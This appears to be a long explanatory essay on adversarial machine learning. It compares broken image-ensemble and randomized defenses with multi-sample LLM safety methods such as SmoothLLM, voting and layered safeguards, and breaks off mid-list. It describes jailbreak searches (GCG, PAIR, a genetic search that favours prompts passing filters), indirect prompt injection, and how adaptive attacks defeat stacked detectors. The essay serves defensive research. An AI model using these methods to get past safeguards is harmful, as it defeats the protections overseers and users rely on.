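# What Broken Ensemble and Randomized Image Defenses Teach About Multi-Sample LLM Safety Methods

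## Image attacks, LLM attacks and the defenses that combine several runs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail and how defenders can respond. During the 2010s, much of the field worked on image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". The field has since moved to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which read text and write replies.

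Some defenses against image attacks and LLM attacks run several models, or one model several times on altered copies of the input, and combine the results into one decision. In vision, most of those that rested on intuition instead of proof failed once somebody designed an attack specifically against them. Researchers now propose similar defenses for LLMs. Here, a multi-sample defense means a safety method that runs an LLM several times on one request and combines the results. The question is how far the failures of the image defenses carry over to these methods.

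### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the values in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person could not see the difference, but GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave the photograph a different label.

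Their explanation uses a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who moves every value by a small amount ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a picture with 150,000 color values and ε = 0.007, the total moves by 1,050m, although no single value has changed noticeably. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum, so a model that withstands noise can still be vulnerable to a deliberately chosen change.

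Finding such a change is an optimization problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that most later work uses:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and δ the change to the image, or perturbation. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label little probability. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker can change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. A common value of ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file.

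The standard way to attack this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works like this:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to move each pixel so that the loss rises.
3. Move every pixel a small step α in that direction, and pull any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge (the "projection").
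4. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then perhaps start again elsewhere and keep the best result.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 replace the current image x with Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues does the same with one big step instead of many small ones.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, but when Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several sample images, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist. PGD also needs useful gradients. Under gradient masking, a defense's gradients stop pointing toward adversarial examples even though such examples still exist nearby, so PGD fails and the defense looks strong. This problem has recurred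 throughout the history of image defenses.

The field's main yardstick is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still gets right under attack. It depends on the attack as much as on the classifier, and a better attack can only lower it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The defended classifier labeled 88.9% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 61.8% under AutoAttack, an off-the-shelf set of attacks, and to about 11% under attacks designed for this defense, with the same 8/255 limit on pixel changes in both tests.

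### What the attacker knows

Any claim that a defense works needs a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can say what would count as breaking the defense. The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack), and a malware author cares only that the malware passes as harmless.

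Attackers are usually classed as white-box or black-box by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can send inputs and read outputs, and often knows little else. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls everything in between "gray-box". An input that fools one model tends to fool others as well, a property called transferability, so black-box attackers can run PGD on a model of their own and use the resulting input against the target. This usually works less well than a white-box attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transferred ones.

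To decide how much a defender should assume the attacker knows, Carlini and colleagues borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says to assume that the attacker knows how the system works and lacks only the key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a slightly lower minimum. It says that a compelling threat model grants the attacker at least knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the model.

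The principle allows a defense to keep a small secret, and randomized defenses rely on this allowance. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying. Random choices that the system makes afresh for each input meet these requirements, as long as the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A single random vector that the system adds to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

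*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes attackers by whether they know the defense. A static attacker may have the model's parameters but is unaware of any defense around it, while an adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to fit. (NIST includes the adaptive attacker in its definition of white-box, which is a pity, since an attacker with only query access can also know the defense and plan for it.) The 61.8% and the 11% above are roughly what the two kinds of attacker achieve against one classifier.

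Carlini and colleagues write that evaluations using only static attacks are "of very limited utility". Existing attacks were tuned against earlier defenses and may not work on a new one. Random testing is even weaker. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker can search for it deliberately.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

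The LLM literature has two main counterparts to the adversarial example. One is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack as a search for a prompt P such that JB(LLM(P)) = 1, where JB is a test that returns 1 for an objectionable response and 0 otherwise.

In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. An attacker hides instructions in data that the model will read, such as a web page or a product review, to divert it from the user's task. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompt as an instruction followed by data. The attacker controls only the data and succeeds if the model's response carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. For example, an assistant asked to summarize a page might send the user to a malicious site. NIST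 explains that this is possible because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel, with no separate marker to distinguish them.

NIST calls this form "indirect" prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any input that changes a model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend. Prompt injection in this broader sense topped OWASP's LLM list in August 2026 for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). It would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent it and few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but an incident count cannot confirm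 it.

Vision researchers report robust accuracy, while LLM researchers report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For jailbreaks, the ASR is the average of JB over all attempts, so it depends on how accurate JB is, and JB is usually another model. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the experts' verdict 88% of the time, and Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, matched it 76% of the time. Llama Guard raised few false alarms (7%) but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose it because they thought it worse to count harmless responses as jailbreaks than to miss some real ones. If it missed as many in their experiments,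 the success rates below are too low.

### Two ways to search for a prompt

Most of the evidence on LLM defenses comes from two kinds of automated search. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, is the more similar of the two to PGD. It keeps the user's request unchanged and appends a string of text, which it optimizes to maximize the probability that the model's reply begins by agreeing to the request. The theory is that a model that has begun to comply will tend to continue.

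PGD does not work directly on text, because a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token cannot be shifted by a small amount such as 0.007. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to pick out promising substitutions. It then runs the model on a batch of them, keeps the one that improves the objective most, and repeats. This requires white-box access and a lot of computation. The configuration that Chao and colleagues used had 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or about 256,000 model runs for each request. The resulting strings tend to be gibberish.

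These strings can still be effective even though they are gibberish. Zou and colleagues used them to get harmful behavior from Vicuna, an open chatbot model, on 99 of 100 test requests. Strings optimized on open models also transferred to closed ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude.

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the method of Chao and colleagues, needs no gradients. An attacker LLM writes a candidate prompt in ordinary language, the target model responds, and a judge scores the response. If the attempt fails, the attacker revises the prompt based on the response and its score. Chao and colleagues ran 30 conversations in parallel with at most three rounds each, so the search uses at most 90 queries.

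On the same 100 requests, PAIR succeeded more often than GCG with a tiny fraction of the queries. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests, using ten queries on average when it worked, while GCG succeeded on 56%. Both methods rarely succeeded against Meta's Llama 2 (4% for PAIR and 2% for GCG). PAIR succeeded on 48% of the requests against GPT-4 and on none against Claude 2. These models are old, so the results are useful for comparing the methods but hardly for judging any current system.

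GCG scores 99 out of 100 on Vicuna in one paper and 56% in another, but the two teams used different requests and different criteria for success. An ASR means little without knowing both, and comparing ASRs across papers is risky even when the attack and the target have the same names.

### Vary, run, combine

The defenses that combine several runs look like a mixed bag, but one formula covers nearly all of them, for images and for text:

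output = A(f1(t1(x)), f2(t2(x)), ..., fN(tN(x)))

The defender makes N variants of the input x with the changes t1 to tN, runs the models f1 to fN on them, and merges the results with a combining rule A, also called an aggregator. A change can leave the input as it is. The models can all be the same LLM, because an LLM normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution and so gives different responses to the same prompt.

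A model ensemble runs N different classifiers on the unchanged image and averages their outputs or takes a vote. Defenses by random transformation use one classifier and alter the image at random before each run, such as by adding noise or rescaling it, and some use only a single run. Feature squeezing, a variant that He and colleagues tested, runs the classifier on the original image and two simplified versions, one with fewer colors and one smoothed, and raises an alarm if the three predictions differ too much. The defense that Zhang and colleagues broke makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of one network, and merges them with a special rule.

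Among LLM defenses, SmoothLLM descends most directly from the image defenses. It changes random characters in N copies of the prompt, runs the LLM on each copy, takes a majority vote on whether the responses are jailbroken, and returns a response that agrees with the majority.

Self-consistency voting was developed to get more correct answers, not to resist attackers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) has the model work through the same question several times and takes the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The same book explains that if each sample is right more than half the time and the samples are independent, the majority of a large enough number of samples is almost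 always right. With a 60% chance per sample, a vote of five is right 68% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98% of the time. This makes voting appealing for safety too, but the calculation assumes independent errors, and Liu and colleagues point out that a prompt injection pushes all the samples toward the same wrong answer.

Sampling with a judge selects one response instead of taking a vote. In best-of-N sampling, A is a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would like them, and the highest-scoring response is selected. SecInfer, a defense by Liu and colleagues, varies the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) from run to run. For open-ended tasks, it groups similar responses, and a judge LLM picks the one that best fits the user's task.

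Stacked filters fit the formula a bit loosely, since their f's are separate checkers that inspect an input or a response rather than answer the request. A is a veto that blocks the input or response if any checker flags it. He et al. built an image version from three detectors that were not designed to work together. For LLMs, NIST describes classifiers on the input and the output as "defense-in-depth", and warns that they may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

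An adaptive attacker can attack any part of the formula. They can look for an input that fools all the f's at once, an input that works on average over the random t's, or a weakness in A.

### What is different about text

The formula is the same in both fields, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that nearly every difference between them makes the LLM problem harder. One reason is that attacks on LLMs are harder to search for. Pixel values are close enough to continuous that gradients work on them directly, but tokens are discrete, so gradient methods work much less well. Automated attacks on image classifiers beat human ones and reliably found the worst cases, whereas Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks on LLMs than automated methods did. A defense that holds against GCG has therefore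 passed a weaker test than an image defense that holds against PGD.

Text also has no counterpart to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes in image attacks. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit was never realistic, but it let everyone measure the same thing, and a defense that failed under it would almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers. An attacker can usually type anything into an LLM. It is also unclear which prompts should count as attacks. For example, if a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, a model that does so has revealed no interesting weakness.

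Image classifiers and LLMs also differ in their outputs. A program can check a label against the answer key, but whether a page of free text is harmful is a judgment, usually made by an LLM that attackers can fool too. Open-ended output limits the defender's choice of A. An image defense can average ten lists of class probabilities, but ten essays have no average, so defenses for open-ended tasks use clusters, judges and reward models instead.

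Rando and colleagues record an opposing view, that stopping jailbreaks might be the simpler problem. An image classifier must be able to output the label "cat", but only for cats, whereas an LLM could in principle never produce certain content for anyone in any context. This seems right as a description of the goal, but it offers no method for reaching it, and a model that refused every request would meet it fully.

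A single failure can also matter more for an LLM than for an image classifier. Robust accuracy is an average over many images, so one more misclassified image lowers it by a fraction of a percent. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from an LLM may need only one response that gives them, however many other attempts the model refuses. PAIR stops searching at the first response that its judge counts as a jailbreak, and a real attacker could stop there too.

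## Why ensembles of image models failed together

An ensemble is appealing as a defense because its detectors don't each have to be good, as long as they fail on different inputs. If an attack gets past each of three detectors 20% of the time, and the detectors fail independently, it gets past all three only 0.8% of the time.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, describe the same hope geometrically. The changes that make one network mislabel an image fill a region in the space of all possible changes. A change that fools several networks must lie where their regions overlap, and the overlap is smaller than any single region.

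The regions where different models fail overlap a great deal, which is why adversarial examples transfer between models. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a conjecture from earlier work. According to the conjecture, image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person, and small changes to an image can disturb them. Networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same patterns, and so have the same weaknesses.

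An attacker who knows the ensemble's members can also search directly for images that fool all of them, rather than relying on an attack against one member to transfer to the others. Even if such images are rare, the attack works if the search can find one.

### One search against every member

He and colleagues tested three combined defenses in 2017, as attackers with full knowledge of each. Their attack differs a little from PGD, which fixes a limit ε and looks for the worst image inside it. They looked for the smallest change that works, by minimizing

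‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(x′), y*)

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. J is a penalty that falls as the classifier F moves toward y*, the attacker's target label, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The distortion is the length ‖x′ − x‖ of the resulting change, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A good defense should make the search fail or force a distortion large enough for a person to notice.

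To attack an ensemble, the attacker adds up the penalties of all its members:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σj J(Fj(x′), y*)

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each step moves the image in a direction that lowers the total penalty across the ensemble. With the usual penalties, a member that already gives y* adds little to this gradient, so the search concentrates on the members that don't yet give y*. Each step needs one gradient per member, so the computation per step grows only in proportion to the size of the ensemble.

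He and colleagues used this sum to attack specialists+1, a defense by Abbasi and Gagné, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For MNIST, the defense uses 21 classifiers, with one generalist trained on all ten digits and two specialists for each digit. The first specialist is trained only on the digits that attacks most often confuse with its assigned digit, and the second on the remaining digits. If the generalist and every specialist trained on a given digit choose that digit, the system returns it. Otherwise all the classifiers vote, and a split vote marks the image as suspicious. Abbasi and Gagné assumed that an attacker could not fool the generalist and all the specialists at once.

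The joint search succeeded on every image, with target digits that He and colleagues had picked at random. All the relevant classifiers voted for the wrong digit, so the system assigned it the highest possible confidence. The average distortion was 2.50, 81% more than a single classifier required. For 33 of the images, the target happened to be a digit that attacks commonly produce. The specialists were supposed to help most in these cases, but a distortion of 1.86 was enough to fool the system.

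### Fooling a comparison of copies

Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, has only one network, so the ensemble members are versions of the image. The network classifies the original, a copy with rounded colors, and a smoothed copy. The two simplifications are meant to complement each other, since rounding removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. For each pair of versions, the detector adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities, and it uses the largest total as its score. Xu and colleagues reported that the detector distinguished attacked images from ordinary ones 99.74% of the time against static attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

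He and colleagues ran the network on both the original and the smoothed image and gave the optimizer both gradients with equal weight. Rounding destroys the gradient, so they left the color-reduced version out of the search and used it only to check candidates. They kept images whose score stayed under 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best for Xu and colleagues on MNIST. The attack succeeded for every image, with an average score of 0.209. The missing gradient did not protect the color-reduced version, because images optimized against the other two versions also worked against it.

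The average distortions show how much each part of the defense contributed:

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colors only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with the comparison | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the full defense more than tripled the distortion, though the changes remained small. Most of the increase came from reducing the images to pure black and white, which does little harm to the digits because they are nearly black and white already. Adding smoothing and the comparison raised the distortion by only another 23%.

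In the CIFAR-10 column, the combined defense appears easier to beat than color reduction alone. This is odd, because an image that gets past the whole defense should normally fool the color-reduced version too. The search against color reduction alone probably did not find the smallest changes that would work. He and colleagues admit that this search relied on finding, by chance, images that still fooled the model after rounding, and that it was not guaranteed to succeed.

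On CIFAR-10, the detector's scores are stronger evidence against the defense than the distortions are. Attacked images scored 0.168 on average, while unaltered photographs scored 0.225. The attacked images scored as more normal than the originals, so lowering the threshold would mostly have produced false alarms.

### Three detectors and a one-way transfer

The third defense that He and colleagues attacked combines three unrelated detectors and rejects an image if any of them flags it. Gong and colleagues trained a network to tell attacked images from originals. Metzen and colleagues' detector makes the same distinction using the classifier's inner layers. Feinman and colleagues' detector measures how unusual an image's representation is in the classifier's last hidden layer.

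To beat a rule of "any one flags", the attacker has to keep the most suspicious detector quiet. He and colleagues wrote this as D(x) = max Dj(x), where Dj(x) is above zero when detector j raises an alarm. They then added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and gave it the score

(D(x) + 1) · max F(x)

where max F(x) is the highest score among the real classes. The eleventh class wins whenever any detector raises an alarm. An ordinary attack that steers this extended classifier to a wrong real class therefore gets past the classifier and all three detectors at once. The distortion rose from 0.11 without any detector to 0.18 with all three, and the change was still invisible.

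He and colleagues suspected that transfer had made this easy. To check, they built examples against each detector alone and tried them on the other two:

| Built against | Also fools Gong | Also fools Metzen | Also fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

Transfer depends heavily on direction, which an average over all the pairs of detectors would hide. Nearly every example that fools the Gong or Metzen detector also fools Feinman's, but examples built against Feinman's rarely fool the other two. Feinman's detector is the weakest of the three, and adding it to either of the others catches only 4% to 8% of the examples that would otherwise have got through.

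Transfer does not explain the whole failure. Only about half of the examples that fooled one of the Gong and Metzen detectors also fooled the other, so combining them would have been useful if transfer were the only problem. But the joint search still found images that fooled both, with a slightly larger change to each image.

### Training the members to fail differently

A natural response is that these members were never trained to be different. Several groups then tried to build the difference into the training.

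In adaptive diversity promoting training (ADP), Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, leave the members free to agree on the correct label and make them disagree about the wrong ones. For each training image, they take every member's probabilities for the wrong labels and scale each list to length one. If the columns of a matrix M hold these lists, the diversity of the ensemble is

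det(MᵀM)

This is the squared volume that the lists span. It is zero if two members have identical lists and reaches its maximum of one when all the lists are at right angles. With three members and ten classes, each member ideally spreads its leftover probability over three wrong labels to which the other two give no probability. An attack that pushes one member toward "frog" should then find no support for "frog" in the other two.

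Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term does nothing on its own, because the best solution still puts all the probability on the correct label and leaves none on the other labels to diversify. They therefore also reward uncertainty in the averaged prediction. With both terms, the accuracy of a three-member ensemble under PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01 rose from 23.4% to 48.4%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced the ensemble's accuracy under attack from 48% to zero using ordinary PGD. The ensemble averages its members' outputs, so PGD on the average already attacks all of them together. Pang and colleagues had measured 48% because they stopped PGD after ten steps of size ε/10, which can move a pixel value by at most ε. The allowed range for each value is 2ε wide, so a value that started near one edge could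 not reach the other.

Tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three attempts per image. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back toward the original along the boundary between right and wrong labels. This attack cut the accuracy to 5%, and repeating it cut the accuracy to 0%.

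They also broke EMPIR, in which one full-precision network and two networks with coarsely rounded numbers take a majority vote. They averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. This is not quite the right target, because the attacker needs only two of the three votes, but accuracy fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. The developers of EMPIR had reported 13.5% at a limit three times as large. (A further ensemble in the same study, based on error-correcting codes, owed its apparent strength to its combining rule.)

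Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted the members' gradients to point in different directions. If two gradients line up, a step that raises one network's loss raises the other's too. They measure the alignment of two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, and during training they penalize

log Σ exp(cos(∇Ja, ∇Jb))

where the sum runs over all pairs of members a and b. This is a smooth stand-in for the alignment of the closest pair. They tested only transferred attacks, from an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data but not the parameters. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, the best of five such attacks left an ordinary five-member ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the diverse one with 50.0%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%.

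Gradients describe a network only in the immediate neighborhood of an image, and *TRS* (2021) shows why this matters. Two networks can have almost the same boundary between right and wrong labels even though their gradients are at right angles nearly everywhere, if the gradients change quickly from point to point. For two networks F and G, the paper proves that the probability that one targeted attack fools both is at most

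(ξF + ξG) / (ℓmin − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξF and ξG are the networks' average losses on ordinary images, and ℓmin is their smallest loss when the attacker's target is treated as the correct label. B is the largest gradient length, S is the largest cosine between the two networks' gradients, and β measures how fast the gradients can change. The bound holds only if ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

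Turning the gradients from parallel (S = 1) to perpendicular (S = 0) shrinks the middle term only from 2εB to about 1.7εB, while halving their length would shrink it to εB. The experiments also suggest that direction matters little in practice, which the bound alone cannot prove. An ensemble trained only for different gradient directions had 0.0% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Adding a simple penalty on gradient length raised this to 15.7%. The full TRS method, which penalizes the longest gradient it can find near each training image, reached 50.5%, but only 15.1% at ε = 0.02.

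### Transferred attacks and direct attacks

Yang and colleagues' DVERGE targets shared weaknesses more directly. It slightly changes a picture of, say, a ship until one member represents it internally much as it would a picture of a frog. It then trains all the other members to label the changed picture "ship". The members take turns in the two roles.

As a way of preventing transfer, this worked remarkably well. In a three-member ensemble, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% under ADP. Under gradient diversity, two of the three members still shared more than 80% of their adversarial examples. (Larger DVERGE ensembles were less tidy: in one with five members, 79% of the examples built against the second member fooled the fourth.)

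But a direct attack on the same kind of three-member ensemble, with the same limit of ε = 0.03, reduced its accuracy to 2.2%. This is probably the clearest evidence in the literature that low transfer between members does not make the ensemble robust. A transfer test checks whether an example found for one member also works on another, but it doesn't search for an example that works on both.

Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of eight-member ensemble on CIFAR-10. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. The figures are accuracies, with ε = 0.03 for both kinds of attack:

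| Training | Unaltered images | Transferred attacks | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Gradient diversity | 92.4% | 21.7% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | 40.8% |

In a demanding test of transferred attacks, Yang and colleagues made 30 altered versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble labeled all 30 correctly. However, they made those versions using ordinary ensembles, as if the attacker did not know about the defense. When they instead used a separate ensemble trained with DVERGE, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. Attackers are usually assumed to know the training method, so 32.0% is the fairer number, and about half of the apparent resistance to transfer came from the attacker's ignorance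 of the defense.

Even the direct results are best read as upper limits, since a stronger attack can lower them. For ADP at ε = 0.01, Pang and colleagues measured 48.4% accuracy, Yang and colleagues got 9.3% for three members with 50 steps of PGD, *TRS* reports 9.0%, and Tramèr and colleagues reached zero with a longer attack. The direct results for DVERGE come from the same kind of test that still gave ADP 9%. Yang and colleagues found that running up to 1,000 steps made little difference, which suggests that their attack was long enough, but not that it was the right kind of attack. The 2.5% for ADP in the table is also a warning sign. An attacker with full access can always use the transferred images as well, so a direct attack that does worse than a transferred one is weaker than it could be.

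### What an ensemble still adds

Ensembles can still make attacks harder. In the tests of He and colleagues, successful attacks needed about 60% more distortion against the three detectors and 81% more against specialists+1. The gain can be large when the attacker may make only very small changes. At ε = 0.01, an ensemble of eight models trained with DVERGE kept 56.5% accuracy under direct attack, compared with 2.8% for eight ordinary models. Yang and colleagues also point out that attackers often cannot see a deployed system's parameters, but concede that these can leak.

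The benefit of forcing an attacker to make larger changes to an image depends on whether the attacker can make them unnoticed. An attacker who can change pixel values by 0.01 unnoticed can usually also change them by 0.03, and at that limit the DVERGE ensemble's accuracy fell to 10.7%.

Ensembles look better when the members are individually robust, but most of the robustness then comes from adversarial training. Going from three adversarially trained members to eight raised accuracy under direct attack only from 48.2% to 48.9%. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised accuracy by 5.6 points on unaltered images and by about two points against transferred attacks, but lowered it by eight points against direct ones. That may be a good tradeoff for a system whose parameters are secret.

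Pang and colleagues reported that ADP also improved adversarially trained ensembles, from 32.8% to 36.2% under PGD at ε = 0.02. However, they used the same ten-step attack that had misled them before. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses that included adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Later ensemble defenses have nevertheless used it. According to a short review in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), one newer way of diversifying an ensemble did not beat the earlier methods, and more recent proposals add adversarial training against a range of publicly available models.

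Diversity can also help when models work separately, without voting. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) ask how many altered inputs an attacker needs for each model in a chosen share of a pool to fail on at least one. They divide this number by the size of the pool, so a low value means that a few inputs defeat many models. To estimate it, they attack all the models jointly, set aside those that fail, and repeat with the rest until the chosen share has failed.

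An experiment on MNIST compared three kinds of model pools. In the first, members differed only in their random starting values. The second also varied the training data and procedure, and the third mixed architectures as well. The mixed-architecture pools required the most separate attacks, even as attackers were allowed to change the images more. This setting favors the defender more than a vote does, because an attacker on a voting ensemble needs a single input that fools enough members at once. But the result shows that models with different architectures share fewer weak spots than models with different starting values.

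The same experiment shows how easily developers can lose that diversity. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 models from the mixed pool and trained them further on 240,000 digit images that a single teacher network had labeled. The number of attacks needed to cover 85% of the pool fell substantially. The success rate against individual models barely changed, so a developer who tested each model separately would have seen almost no sign of the loss.

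## Do LLM samples and safeguards fail together?

Developers often protect an LLM with several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. As with image detectors, the benefit depends on how often the safeguards fail on the same input. For two safeguards, an exact formula describes this relationship.

Suppose that a share p1 of attacks gets past the first layer and a share p2 gets past the second, and that either layer can stop an attack on its own. If both layers see the same inputs, the share that gets past both is

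p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the share of attacks that would get past both layers if the layers failed independently. ρ is the correlation between getting past one layer and getting past the other. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If each layer lets through 20% of attacks, 4% get past both when the layers are independent. With ρ = 0.6, the figure is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, or 13.6%. The second layer then stops only 32% of the attacks that pass the first, rather than 80%.

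All of these numbers come from a particular collection of attacks. An attacker who has found one prompt that passes both layers can send that prompt every time, so the averages don't predict how often that attacker will succeed.

### Repeated samples of one model

Several samples from one LLM share the same weights and the same prompt, and differ only in the random choice of tokens. Suppose the model complies with a harmful prompt x with probability q(x) on each run. For that prompt, the runs are independent, so two runs both comply with probability q(x)². Averaging over many prompts and comparing the result with the formula gives

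ρ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the average of q. If every prompt has the same 20% chance of success, ρ is 0 and extra samples help a lot. If the model always answers a fifth of the prompts and never answers the rest, ρ is 1 and extra samples are useless.

Real models seem closer to the second case. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times across four levels of randomness, and an LLM judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 72% to 82% of the requests, depending on the model, all 20 responses got the same label. Some of the remaining variation came from the judge rather than the model.

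The disagreements were mostly about borderline requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this standard, 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Repeated sampling can therefore identify requests that a model answers inconsistently, but a successful attack can still produce consistent responses.

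These requests had no attack added. An attacker would look for a prompt with q(x) close to 1, so that nearly all the samples fail together. Self-consistency voting fails under prompt injection for the same reason. A separate safeguard has a better chance of helping, because it may still flag a prompt that the model readily answers.

### Seven safeguards and three questions

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how seven safeguards fail together. They protected two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama 2 7B. The safeguards were:

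- a likelihood filter, which blocks prompts containing a stretch of text that the model finds very improbable;
- an anomaly filter, which looks for unusual tokens;
- two probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations at an early and a middle layer;
- a guard model, a separate LLM with 8 billion parameters that checks both the prompt and the response;
- a refusal reminder in the system prompt;
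- a perturb-and-vote wrapper based on SmoothLLM, with four copies of the prompt and 10% of the characters changed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack was a genetic search. It keeps a population of prompts, each made of ordinary sentences followed by a harmful request, and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones. It has the same objective as GCG, but it also accounts for the safeguard by ranking any prompt that passes a filter above any prompt that the filter blocks. They used 100 harmful requests and ran the search three times with different random seeds.

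They point out that "these safeguards fail together" can mean three things:

1. The same requests are vulnerable. An attacker who targets each safeguard separately succeeds on the same harmful requests, though perhaps with different prompts.
2. The same prompt passes both safeguards. This is what ρ measures in the formula.
3. The assembled stack fails when somebody attacks all of it at once.

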